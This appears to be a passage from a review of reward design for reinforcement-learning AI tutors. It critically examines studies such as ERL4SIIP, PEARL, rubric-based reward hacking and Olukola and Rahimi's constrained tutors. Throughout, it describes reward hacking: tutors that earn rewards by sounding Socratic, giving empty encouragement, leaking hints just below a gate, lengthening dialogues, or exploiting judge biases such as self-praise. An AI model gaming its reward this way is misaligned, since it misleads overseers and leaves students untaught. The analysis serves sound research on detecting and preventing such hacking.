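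Eight competitive chess players compared this tutor with two others. One had no reinforcement learning, and the other had trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. The players gave 74 sets of ratings without knowing which tutor had written each explanation.

| Tutor | Explanations without a misleading error | Guidance, 1 to 5 | Personalisation, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
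| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim came first on all three measures, but a more realistic student may not be the reason. Its reward included the two extra scores, while the reward for the GPT-5.4 version did not. The tutor's largest advantages were on the two measures that resemble those scores. One score penalised false statements about the board, and the raters checked for misleading errors. The other rewarded a chosen teaching style, and the raters judged personalisation for a student who prefers to learn through questions. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra scores depend on the simulator too, because they are calculated from its internal workings, which a closed model such as GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a practical advantage of having one's own simulator, but it doesn't show that imitating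 students more closely produces a better tutor.

The difference was 0.23 points on guidance, the measure least tied to the extra scores. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the standard error of that difference is 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance. A fairer comparison would add similar checks for accuracy and style to the GPT-5.4 reward, or remove them from the other reward.

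The raters were also judging explanations rather than learning from them. A player might rate an explanation highly and still make the same mistake in the next game. The simulator can't show whether the learning lasts either, because it models only one response to one piece of guidance. Yang and colleagues leave for future work how people remember and forget over many lessons.

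## Layered rewards: rules first, then teaching quality, then student outcome

A test at the end of a simulated lesson can give the same score to a tutor that hands over solutions and one that makes the student work. It also gives the training algorithm little information about which of the tutor's moves were good. Many designers therefore add rules the tutor must follow and ratings of how well it teaches. In a hierarchical reward, teaching quality and student progress count only if the tutor has followed the rules.

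### One reward in three layers

ERL4SIIP, a system Jiang and colleagues released in December 2025, uses a hierarchical reward to train a tutor to teach by asking questions that connect several subjects. In one example lesson, a pupil asks when a fern will flower. The tutor has the pupil turn the leaf over, guides the pupil towards the idea of spores, which need water, and then asks why the fern grows in the shade near a tap and not on the playground.

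The tutor gets a reward after every turn:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -5\,P & \text{if } P > \tau \\ R_{\text{process}} + 2\,R_{\text{outcome}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A language model rates the tutor's message for direct answers, for false links between subjects, and for violations such as factual errors or disrespect. The gate penalty P, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the highest of the three ratings. The threshold τ is close to zero, so even a mild violation fails the gate. For the process reward, a language model rates the tutor's questioning, the links between subjects, and the fit to the student. The outcome reward combines the change in the simulated student's mastery and misconceptions with a language model's rating of the student's reply for signs of transfer, integration and critical thinking.

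Three invented cases show how the formula works:

| The tutor's turn | Gate penalty | Process | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 0.6 | ignored | ignored | −5 × 0.6 = −3.0 |
| Sounds Socratic but teaches nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 + 2 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Is plainer but teaches something | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.8 |

The gate prevents high scores elsewhere in a message from offsetting the penalty for giving the answer. If the message that gave the answer also had perfect process and outcome scores, a plain sum would be 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. With the gate, the reward stays at −3.0.

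However, the process and outcome rewards are added together, so the tutor can earn the process reward without teaching anything. In this example, it earns more by sounding Socratic than by teaching. A larger weight on the outcome would fix this case but not others. With an outcome weight of 3, the plainer turn would earn 1.05, more than the Socratic-sounding turn, but a similar plain turn with an outcome of 0.15 would earn only 0.75, which is less.

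Multiplying the scores, as Yang and colleagues did for their chess tutor, would fix this. The turn that teaches nothing would earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the plainer one would earn 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. But a good diagnostic question would also earn nothing, because it helps only when the tutor uses the reply. So multiplying makes more sense for a whole lesson than for a single turn.

Over a whole lesson, the process reward can outweigh the outcome reward by much more. A simulated student that starts with a mastery of 0.4 of a concept can gain at most 0.6, unless it forgets and relearns part of it along the way. The process reward has no such limit, so fifteen Socratic-looking turns at 0.9 each add up to 13.5 before discounting.

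The gate also works only within a turn. In the example, a tutor that gives the answer scores 3.9 points less than one that asks a Socratic-looking question, because it takes the 3.0 penalty and misses the 0.9 that the question would have earned. If giving the answer raises the rewards of later turns by more than 3.9, the tutor still gains by giving it.

### A student that learns when a judge approves

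Whether the outcome reward can correct for empty questioning depends on how the simulated student learns. ERL4SIIP's simulator stores a mastery m for each concept. A language model rates the difficulty d of the tutor's message on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the mastery then changes as follows:

$$m_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} m + \alpha\,(1-m) & \text{if } m \le d \le m + w \\ m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

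α is the simulated student's learning rate, and w is the width of the range of difficulty it can learn from. This range represents the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone. If m is 0.40, w is 0.20 and α is 0.30, a message of difficulty 0.55 raises mastery to 0.58, while one of difficulty 0.65 leaves it at 0.40.

This rule doesn't depend on how clear the explanation is, so a clumsy message and an excellent one both add 0.18 if the language model rates their difficulty as suitable. An ambiguous message can give the simulated student a misconception, but this depends on another language model rating. Mastery also fades when the tutor neglects a concept, which encourages the tutor to return to it. However, the simulator measures time in dialogue steps, so this forgetting doesn't show what a student would remember a month later.

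The reward is therefore partly circular. The process reward already includes a rating of how well the message suits the student's level, and the mastery gain depends on a rating of nearly the same thing. A model that misjudges difficulty could inflate both, even though they look like separate evidence about teaching and learning. Adak and colleagues warn more generally that a verifier can share biases with the simulator. Jiang and colleagues tested no human learners, so they have no independent check that people would learn from the tutor.

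They did ask four education experts to pick the most authentic reply in each of 100 sets of three replies to the same tutor message. The experts chose the real student's reply 42.1% of the time, the simulator's 41.7% and an older simulator's 17.2%. (These figures add up to 101%, which is more than rounding can explain.) If every expert judged all 100 sets, the standard error of the difference between the real students and the simulator is about 4.6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The experts also judged only how the replies read, not how the simulator learns.

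Jiang and colleagues also checked their automatic judge. Five experts and GPT-4-Turbo rated how realistic the simulated students were in 40 dialogues, and their scores had a correlation of 0.88. This agreement is weak support for using an LLM to rate the tutor's teaching, which most of the reward and much of the evaluation depend on.

### What the process reward adds

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without the process reward. Socratic consistency, which measures whether the tutor keeps to a coherent plan of questioning, was 65.4% with the process reward and 30.2% without it. A prompted Qwen3 model without further training scored 34.6%, so training without the process reward seems not to have helped on this measure.

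This is partly expected, because the process reward encourages good questioning and Socratic consistency measures nearly the same thing. The results for the simulated students are more informative. With the full reward, the students connected ideas from different subjects 58.1% of the time, and their critical thinking count was 3.85. Without the process reward, these figures fell to 38.5% and 1.55. But both sets of figures come from the same simulator that the tutor trained on.

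Jiang and colleagues blame the credit assignment problem. That may be part of the explanation, but late rewards can't be all of it, because their formula also gives an outcome reward after every turn. The outcome reward may also be too crude to distinguish good questions from bad ones, since it raises mastery by the same amount for any message of suitable difficulty.

### PEARL's eight separate scores

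*PEARL*, from May 2026, scores whole dialogues, and its gate checks whether the tutor completed the lesson. A dialogue that stops too early gets the lowest score on all eight criteria. This penalizes a tutor that keeps withholding help without making progress, which a gate on direct answers would allow. But whether the tutor leaks the answer is only one of the eight criteria, so high scores on the others can compensate for a leak.

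Averaging the eight scores would give the most influence to whichever criterion varies most. If scores for avoiding leaks range from 0.1 to 0.9 and scores for emotional support range from 0.7 to 0.9, differences in the average will mostly reflect leaks. PEARL therefore compares eight dialogues about the same problem, as GRPO does, but calculates a separate advantage for each criterion and then averages the eight advantages.

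Normalising each criterion separately can make a trivial difference count as much as a serious one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Suppose seven dialogues score 0.9 for emotional support and the eighth scores 0.7. The eighth has an advantage of about −2.65 on that criterion, and it would have the same advantage if it had scored 0.1.

To remove trivial differences, PEARL first rounds each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Scores of 0.82 and 0.88, for example, both become 0.9. But 0.79 becomes 0.7 and 0.81 becomes 0.9, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.2.

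The table shows how PEARL's own judge scored the tutor, out of 100, as the researchers added each part of the method.

| Version | Average of eight criteria | Avoiding leaks | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 75.9 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on combined scores | 88.6 | 74.1 | 16.7 |
| Separate advantages added | 91.0 | 84.7 | 16.4 |
| Rounding added | 92.1 | 84.7 | 15.0 |
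| Length penalty added | 92.9 | 89.3 | 6.9 |

Training on the combined scores raised the average by seven points, but the score for avoiding leaks got slightly worse. A gate on direct answers would penalize this trade-off. Computing a separate advantage for each score raised the score for avoiding leaks by more than ten points, which is good evidence that leak avoidance had been getting too little weight.

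The length penalty was small, but it more than halved the length of the dialogues. A dialogue that scores 0.9 and runs five turns longer than the shortest completed one still gets 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.89. The penalty probably had such a large effect because, when all eight dialogues have the same rounded score, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage.

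PEARL's trained tutor scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 with the judge used in training, at 92.9 to 91.8, but lower when Gemini-3.1-Pro was the judge, at 84.2 to 85.7. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred GPT-5.1 in 52% of pairs and PEARL in 38%. The training judge therefore seems to have overrated the tutor. Teachers still preferred PEARL to the model it started from, choosing PEARL in 64% of pairs and the older model in 31%.

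### Gates compared with weighted sums

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between its parts. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children with the reward

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{depth}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{curiosity}} - 0.2\,R_{\text{direct}}$$

The depth reward compares the thinking the tutor's message demands with that in the child's question, on a six-level scale from remembering to creating. The curiosity reward depends on features such as analogies and rhetorical questions. The penalty is the fraction of listed key terms, such as "photosynthesis", that the tutor uses before the child does.

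Moving up one level of thinking adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the reward, and using one of four key terms subtracts 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The tutor therefore increases its reward by giving away a term whenever this makes its question one level more demanding. With a gate, designers don't have to decide how much of one goal to trade for the other, which is why Macina and colleagues used gates in EDUARDO.

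Yet Wang and colleagues got better results without the penalty. They counted a lesson as successful if the simulated child stated the concept and the tutor never used the key terms. Removing the penalty raised the success rate from 43.3% to 63.3% and reduced leaks from 23.3% to 13.3%. They suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor needed for good hints. But the test had only 30 questions, so the success rates differed by six lessons and the leak rates by three. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference in success is about 13 percentage points. These results are a reason to test whether a penalty helps, but they aren't strong evidence that penalties backfire.

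The weights in a summed reward can vary. *EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewards single replies for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity, each scored from 0 to 5. It gives more credit for progress on whichever quality is furthest from full marks. If replies to a question average 4.5 for helpfulness and 3.0 for creativity, an extra point for creativity counts about four times as much as an extra point for helpfulness. It also reduces the credit, by up to half, when a reply gains on one quality and loses on another. The method prevents easy criteria from dominating, but it assumes that full marks on every criterion is the right goal, and a student who needs one clear explanation may not benefit from a more creative one.

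If a gate gives every failure the same penalty, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of eight dialogues that all fail. When dialogues fail independently 80% of the time, this happens in 17% of groups. At a failure rate of 95%, it happens in 66% of groups, and at 99%, in 92%. If a single violation is enough to fail a dialogue, longer dialogues fail more often. A tutor with a 5% chance of breaking a rule on each turn will fail about 40% of ten-turn dialogues.

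ERL4SIIP reduces this problem by making the penalty proportional to the violation. A message with a gate penalty of 0.9 receives −4.5 and one with 0.3 receives −1.5, so the tutor can still learn that the second is better. This works only if the judge can rate a violation's severity as well as detect it. Before starting reinforcement learning, PEARL instead taught its tutor to complete lessons by training it on 193,000 examples from a stronger model's dialogues.

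A gate is also sensitive to small errors near its threshold. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives a gate penalty of 0.05 to a harmless hint that would otherwise have earned 0.9. Subtracting the penalty would leave 0.65, but the gate makes the reward −0.25. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently misreads the same kind of hint.

One hint in the fern lesson is an unclear case. To get the pupil to think of spores, the tutor adds that the structure acts like a seed but needs water. This supplies most of the idea without using the word "spores". Wherever the designer sets the threshold, the tutor gets more reward by stopping just short of it, so training will tend to produce many hints like this one.

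A gate is most reliable when a program can check the rule. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains educational agents that edit a learner's files, profile and reminders. A program compares the result with what the request allowed, and any critical violation, such as damage to protected data, sets the reward to zero. Otherwise, checks of the agent's actions make up 70% of the reward and an LLM's rating of the content makes up 30%. Similar checks could verify a tutor's arithmetic, but no simple program can decide whether a hint gives away too much.

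### How far judges agree with teachers

Most of these rewards therefore depend on an LLM judge, which researchers usually test by comparing its judgments with teachers'. PEARL's judge was trained on 803,000 examples labelled by Gemini-3-Pro. On 300 pairs of dialogues, it chose the same dialogue as experienced teachers 82% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 78% of the time. Two education reward models from other groups scored 51% and 46%, about the same as guessing.

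The 82% is an average over easy and hard comparisons. PEARL's judge agreed with the teachers on 94% of pairs when another model's scores for the two dialogues were far apart, but on only 69% when the scores were close. Training compares eight dialogues by the same tutor about the same problem, and many of these will be similar, so 69% is probably the better guide to how reliable the reward is.

Agreement also depends on what the judge is rating. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), LLM ratings of replies correlated at 0.71 with ratings by people who had tutored mathematics. The correlation was 0.79 for how caring a reply was but only 0.54 for how useful it was. An LLM judge may therefore be better at rewarding a tutor's tone than its usefulness, although tone is probably easier to fake.

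Teachers' approval is also a poor guide to how students react. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) examined AI comments on more than 20,000 essay drafts by English learners. Teachers rated the comments highly, and students gave more likes than dislikes, but the comments teachers rated highly were not reliably the ones students liked. The study didn't test students before and after the feedback, so it can't show whether teachers or students were better judges of what helped.

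*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) recommends treating a change in how a tutor helps and an improvement in learning as separate findings. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) studies tutors optimised for an automatic measure of how well they adapt to the student. According to its subtitle, this kind of optimisation can even make tutoring worse.

### Reward hacking under a rubric

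Designers often try to make a judge more reliable by giving it a rubric, a list of specific criteria to check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how this fails, though it doesn't involve tutoring. It trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that a judge credited.

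They trained the model separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies served as a reference panel. The weak judge agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

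| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit late in training was therefore undeserved. The judge's scores kept rising, so they could not be used to tell when to stop training. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

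Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help classify 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the other 29%, the answer was on roughly the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

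A judge could easily make all three mistakes when grading a tutor. If a criterion requires the tutor to ask for an explanation and then check it, the judge might give credit for the question alone. It might also credit the tutor with diagnosing a misconception the tutor never identified, or accept a general question about fractions as help with the student's particular error.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, the three panel models compared answers from before and after training. Using the rubric, they chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without it, they chose the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

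This is probably because rubrics mostly reward a model for including things. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including required content, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but it met slightly fewer of the others. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

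This evidence is limited because the panel consists of language models that may share blind spots with the training judges, and because the researchers trained each version only once. They also didn't test whether a rubric with more criteria for avoiding errors would prevent the decline.

A rubric for tutoring could easily have the same imbalance. Listing what a good tutor includes, such as questions, encouragement and prompts to reflect, is much easier than listing every way to waste a student's time. Consistent with this, PEARL's dialogues grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds before its designers added the length penalty.

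*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The listed biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and statements that the answer itself is good. A tutor could exploit the last of these by ending every lesson with "Now you really understand this". Repeating the measurement reduces the noise but not the bias, as with a test that rewards telling.

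Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model improves, the difference shrinks. In all four experiments, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 training steps of when those scores peaked.

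Another remedy, from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), makes the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same ones every time. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. In tests on medicine and science, removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Neither remedy adds criteria that the designers forgot, so they still need to check a tutor's rubric against judgements made without it and against what students can do after tutoring.

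## Simulations built to expose reward hacking in tutors

Mahmoud and colleagues had to consult a panel of stronger models to find where a weak judge had given undeserved credit. Reward hacking is easier to detect in a small simulation, where researchers decide how each action affects the student. They can include one action that raises the proxy reward but teaches nothing, then count how often a trained tutor chooses it.

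### Encouragement that teaches nothing

*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) simulates a tutor for a Python course with 27 concepts. At every turn the tutor chooses one of eight actions, such as giving a hint, an example or an exercise. Encouraging the student can raise engagement by up to 0.8, more than any other action, but never raises mastery. A typical teaching action raises mastery by about 0.01.

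They compared four tutors. One was rewarded only for engagement (E) and another only for increases in mastery (M). The third had a mixed reward,

$$R = 0.3\,E + 0.5\,M + 0.2\,A$$

where A scores how appropriate the action is. The fourth had the same mixed reward and two constraints. It could teach a concept only after the student had mastered the prerequisites, and a filter limited its use of undemanding actions. For this filter, the researchers rated the cognitive demand of each action from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge, and required an average of at least 0.4 over ten turns.

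Each tutor taught 30 sessions, ten each with a struggling, an average and an advanced student. Each session had 150 turns, so the experiment's 120 sessions had 18,000 turns in total.

| Tutor | Turns spent on encouragement | Average demand | Average mastery gain per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.28 | 0.012 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 0.31 | 0.013 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.39 | 0.018 |
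| Mixed reward with constraints | 12.2% | 0.43 | 0.017 |

The mixed reward gives mastery the largest weight, yet it produced the most encouragement, partly because of how the program scales each term. It multiplies engagement by 3 and mastery by 100 before applying the weights, so one encouragement can earn 0.3 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.72, while a typical mastery gain earns 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. (Olukola and Rahimi give 0.24 for the encouragement, which leaves out the factor of 3.) The comparison with mastery is rough because teaching actions can also raise engagement, but it shows that a weight of 0.5 doesn't make mastery half of the reward.

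It is less clear why the engagement-only tutor chose encouragement less often than the mixed one. The engagement-only tutor gave hints slightly more often than encouragement, so either hints sometimes raised engagement as much as encouragement did, or the tutor hadn't finished learning.

The tutors also couldn't plan ahead, because they used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward and ignores later effects. Delayed rewards therefore can't have caused the failure, but the experiment doesn't show what a tutor that plans ahead would do.

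### The Reward Hacking Severity Index

Olukola and Rahimi measure the problem with a Reward Hacking Severity Index (RHSI), which is high when a tutor earns a large reward while breaking rules of good teaching:

$$\text{RHSI} = \frac{V}{V_{\max}} \times \sqrt{\frac{v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2}{3}}$$

V is the tutor's average total reward, and V_max is the highest such total among the four tutors. The other three numbers are violation rates between 0 and 1:

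- v₁ is the share of ten-turn windows in which the student made too little progress.
- v₂ is the share of those windows in which the average demand was below 0.4.
- v₃ is the share of turns at which the engagement reward collected so far was more than 1.2 times the mastery reward, with both on a common scale.

The mixed tutor had a total reward of 77.95, and the engagement-only tutor had the maximum, 148.84, so the first factor is 77.95 / 148.84 ≈ 0.524. The mixed tutor's violation rates were 0.517, 0.580 and 0.704. The average of their squares is 0.366, and the second factor is its square root, 0.605. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.317.

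| Tutor | Share of highest reward | Too little progress | Too little demand | Too much engagement reward | RHSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.708 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Mixed reward | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.580 | 0.704 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 0.319 | 0.250 | 0.391 | 0.329 | 0.105 |
| Mixed reward with constraints | 0.433 | 0.214 | 0.058 | 0.345 | 0.102 |

This index uses broken rules instead of the low true return in Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. That could be useful in a real classroom, but in a simulation it is simpler to look at the mastery gain.

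The first factor also has a problem with units, because each total seems to be measured in the tutor's own reward. The mastery-only tutor's total was 47.5, which is close to its average gain of 0.0177 multiplied by 27 concepts and then by 100. If mastery gains were multiplied by 200 instead of 100, this tutor would still rank the actions in the same order, but its total reward would double and its index would rise from 0.105 to 0.21. Small differences in the index therefore mean very little.

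### Is reward design insufficient?

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that tutors may need constraints in addition to well-designed rewards. Their results support this only weakly, because changing the reward worked about as well as adding constraints. The mastery-only tutor, which had no constraints, had almost the same index as the constrained tutor, and a comparison of individual sessions found no clear difference between the two (p = 0.072).

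The mastery-only tutor was rewarded for the student's actual mastery, which the simulator stores as a number. A real tutor would have to use an estimate, which it might learn to inflate, so the experiment doesn't establish that designers can simply reward mastery. The mixture of engagement and mastery failed, but the researchers acknowledge that they tried only one set of weights.

The index also favours the constrained tutor because one of the three rules it measures is the demand rule, which the filter enforces. If we leave that rule out and average the other two in the same way, the mastery-only and constrained tutors both have a violation score of 0.29. The mastery-only tutor broke the demand rule so often because it spent two thirds of its turns on explanations. Its students learned just as much, so the simulation gives no reason to count this as bad teaching.

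Average mastery gains were higher with the constrained tutor than with the mixed one for all three kinds of student, by about a third overall. None of these differences was statistically significant (p > 0.14), but with ten sessions for each kind of student, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

A tutor choosing at random would have been a useful comparison. It would pick encouragement 12.5% of the time, with an average demand of 0.46. The constrained tutor picked encouragement 12.2% of the time, with an average demand of 0.43, and used each action between 8.6% and 18.4% of the time. Much of its advantage may therefore come from spreading its choices across actions rather than from learning which action suits which student.

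A tutor can exploit a constraint just as it can any other proxy. For example, one that gave six encouragements and four challenges in every ten turns would meet the demand rule exactly. The constrained tutor also stayed close to the limit. When the researchers rescored its sessions with most of the demand ratings lowered by a fifth, its violation rate for that rule rose from 6% to 74%. Those ratings are judgements about how hard students have to think, so an error of a fifth is quite possible.

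Olukola and Rahimi also removed each constraint in turn. Without the demand filter, the tutor often repeated a single action. In one session it gave 137 simple explanations in 150 turns, and in another, 133 encouragements. Without the prerequisite rule, demand violations rose to 60%, even though the filter was still on. They suggest that the tutor used a narrower range of actions, but a filter that worked as described should have prevented most of these violations.

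### MC-CPO: constraints during training

In MC-CPO (mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation), Olukola and Rahimi build the constraints into the training algorithm. The reward is engagement alone, but the tutor can present a concept only if the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is above a threshold, which was 0.7 in the larger experiments. All other concepts have zero probability of being chosen.

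Three further rules concern progress, cognitive demand, and engagement without learning. Breaking a rule adds to its cost, and each cost has a budget. The algorithm maximises

$$J_E - \sum_{i=1}^{3} \lambda_i\,(J_i - d_i)$$

where J_E is the expected engagement reward, J_i is the expected cost of breaking rule i, d_i is its budget, and λ_i is the price of going over it. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the policy and then the prices:

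$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_i + \beta\,(J_i - d_i)\bigr)$$

β is a small step size. If a cost is 12, its budget is 10 and β is 0.1, the price rises by 0.2. If the cost later falls to 9, the price drops by 0.1. The designer therefore sets a limit and lets training find the penalty needed to enforce it. This is easier than guessing a weight, as the designers of TutorRL had to, but at any given moment the tutor is still maximising a weighted sum. Only the prerequisite rule is absolute, and it is only as accurate as the mastery estimates. Olukola and Rahimi also warn that slow learners would have fewer activities to choose from for longer.

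In the simplest test, the tutor chooses once between an action that earns a reward of 1 but teaches nothing and an action that earns 0.6 and teaches. An unconstrained tutor chose the first 99.9% of the time, while a tutor trained with MC-CPO almost always chose the second. The researchers also trained a tutor without constraints and then added a filter that blocked the first action. This tutor earned almost nothing, which they take as evidence that constraints have to be part of training. But it earned so little because the filter left it with nothing to do. A filter that switched to the second action would also have earned 0.6.

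A second test had five concepts in a chain and five turns per episode. The useless action again earned 1, and teaching any available concept earned 0.6.

| Method | Turns spent on the useless action | Engagement reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 93% | 4.77 |
| Useless action blocked after training | 0% | 2.94 |
| MC-CPO | 30% | 3.54 |

Olukola and Rahimi describe MC-CPO's policy as safe and better rewarded than the filtered one, but its extra reward of 0.60 must come from the useless action. Five teaching turns earn 0.6 each, or 2.94 in total after discounting, whichever concepts the tutor teaches, and choosing the useless action 30% of the time accounts for the whole difference. MC-CPO was still the better teacher, since the student's mastery rose in more of its turns than in the filtered tutor's, but it had not stopped hacking its reward.

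### A penalty that should have worked

The larger experiments used neural networks and 15 concepts. One tutor had a fixed penalty in its reward, equal to half the progress cost plus the full cost of engagement without learning. It got exactly the same results as the tutor with no penalty, and the researchers conclude that adding penalties to the reward is ineffective.

The paper's figures suggest a different explanation. The penalised tutor had an engagement reward of 34.64, a progress cost of 0.92 and a cost of 27.14 for engagement without learning. Its total reward, which subtracts half the progress cost, was 34.64 − 0.46 − 27.14 = 7.04. MC-CPO's policy would have earned 32.73 − 0.44 − 23.14 = 9.15 on the same formula. MC-CPO's policy therefore scores higher on the penalised reward, but training on that reward failed to find a policy that good. This suggests a problem with the training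 or the code, and doesn't show that the penalty was the wrong reward.

Olukola and Rahimi also built simulators with 14 concepts each from the records of Junyi Academy and XES3G5M. MC-CPO raised the average mastery gain per episode by 18.3% in the Junyi simulator and by 54.0% in the XES3G5M simulator. The records supplied the prerequisites, but the program still simulated the learning, so no student received these lessons. MC-CPO met all of its cost budgets in only two of ten runs on XES3G5M and in none of the ten on Junyi.

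Another problem with the XES3G5M result is that the unconstrained tutor's reward, index and three costs are the same as in the purely simulated 15-concept course. Either the student records made no difference to this tutor or the figures were copied from the earlier experiment. None of the MC-CPO experiments included a tutor rewarded only for mastery, although such a tutor had done about as well as the constrained one in the Python course.

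### Correct answers without an upgrade

The 26.5% and 3.1% rates of activity without rising mastery on Junyi Academy and XES3G5M come from the same records. Olukola and Rahimi counted correct answers that brought no recorded increase in mastery, using samples of 340,988 and 199,605 interactions rather than the full datasets.

The two rates measure different things. Junyi records when it raises or lowers a student's level. For XES3G5M, the researchers estimated mastery with a moving average of correct answers, so a correct answer almost always raises the estimate. They attribute the gap between the platforms to differences between the students, who answered 65% of questions correctly on Junyi and 83% in XES3G5M. But more correct answers would create more opportunities for the events being counted, which should have made the XES3G5M rate higher.

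Even on Junyi, a correct answer without an upgrade may just be practice that hasn't yet changed the student's level. According to *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021), Junyi began with open-source code from Khan Academy, an American learning site. On Khan Academy, a student's level after an exercise depends on the share of questions she got right, and she needs at least 70% to reach the level called Familiar. If Junyi has a similar rule, the first nine correct answers in a ten-question exercise can't produce an upgrade, even if she is learning.

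ASSISTments, another learning platform, provides a stricter example. IEEE DataPort's *Knowledge Tracing* describes a dataset in which students normally had to answer three questions in a row correctly to master a skill. A student who gets the first three right masters the skill as quickly as possible, but two of her three correct answers bring no upgrade. By the measure used for Junyi, her rate of engagement without learning would be 67%.

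These events could also come from a student who has already reached the top level or is reviewing old material. Some of them may be wasted practice, but the count can't separate that from useful practice. Olukola and Rahimi also don't show that either platform chose exercises to maximise engagement, so there may have been no reward to hack. A better test would compare the later unaided results of students who had many such events with those of similar students who had few.

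### A tutor that favoured quizzes

In a simulation, both the reward and the simulated student can cause failures. In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a tutor to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing. The simulated student's knowledge of each concept could rise from level 0 to level 3 but never fall. The tutor lost 1 point per step, gained 1 for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for a wrong one, and earned 500 when the student had mastered everything.

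Training cut the number of steps to mastery from 37.3 to 25.3 in one version and 26.1 in another. Quizzes made up 36.1% and 38.6% of the tutor's actions in these versions, compared with a third for a tutor that followed a fixed sequence. Review fell to about 30% of actions. According to Hallmark, review has no special value for a student who never forgets, so the tutor favoured the action with an immediate reward.

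This plausibly explains why review became less common, but the shift was small. A 25-step lesson with 36.1% quizzes has about nine quizzes, while the fixed sequence had about 12. Since the trained tutor gave fewer quizzes, most of its speed can't have come from quizzing more.

The extra point for a quiz was also small compared with the final bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, each additional step reduces the present value of the 500 points by a tenth. This loss is about 3.6 points at the start of a 25-step lesson and grows as the end approaches. A quiz that didn't help the student advance would therefore have lowered the tutor's total discounted reward. More likely, quizzes helped the student advance about as well as the other actions did, and the extra point made them slightly more rewarding for the tutor.

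Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile with the description. A completed lesson of about 25 steps should earn at least 470 points, but the average totals were 123 and 126. The random tutor also took exactly 37.33 steps in every run, which is odd if its choices were random. Hallmark presents the paper as work in progress and hasn't tested a student who forgets, so it's unknown whether forgetting would restore review.

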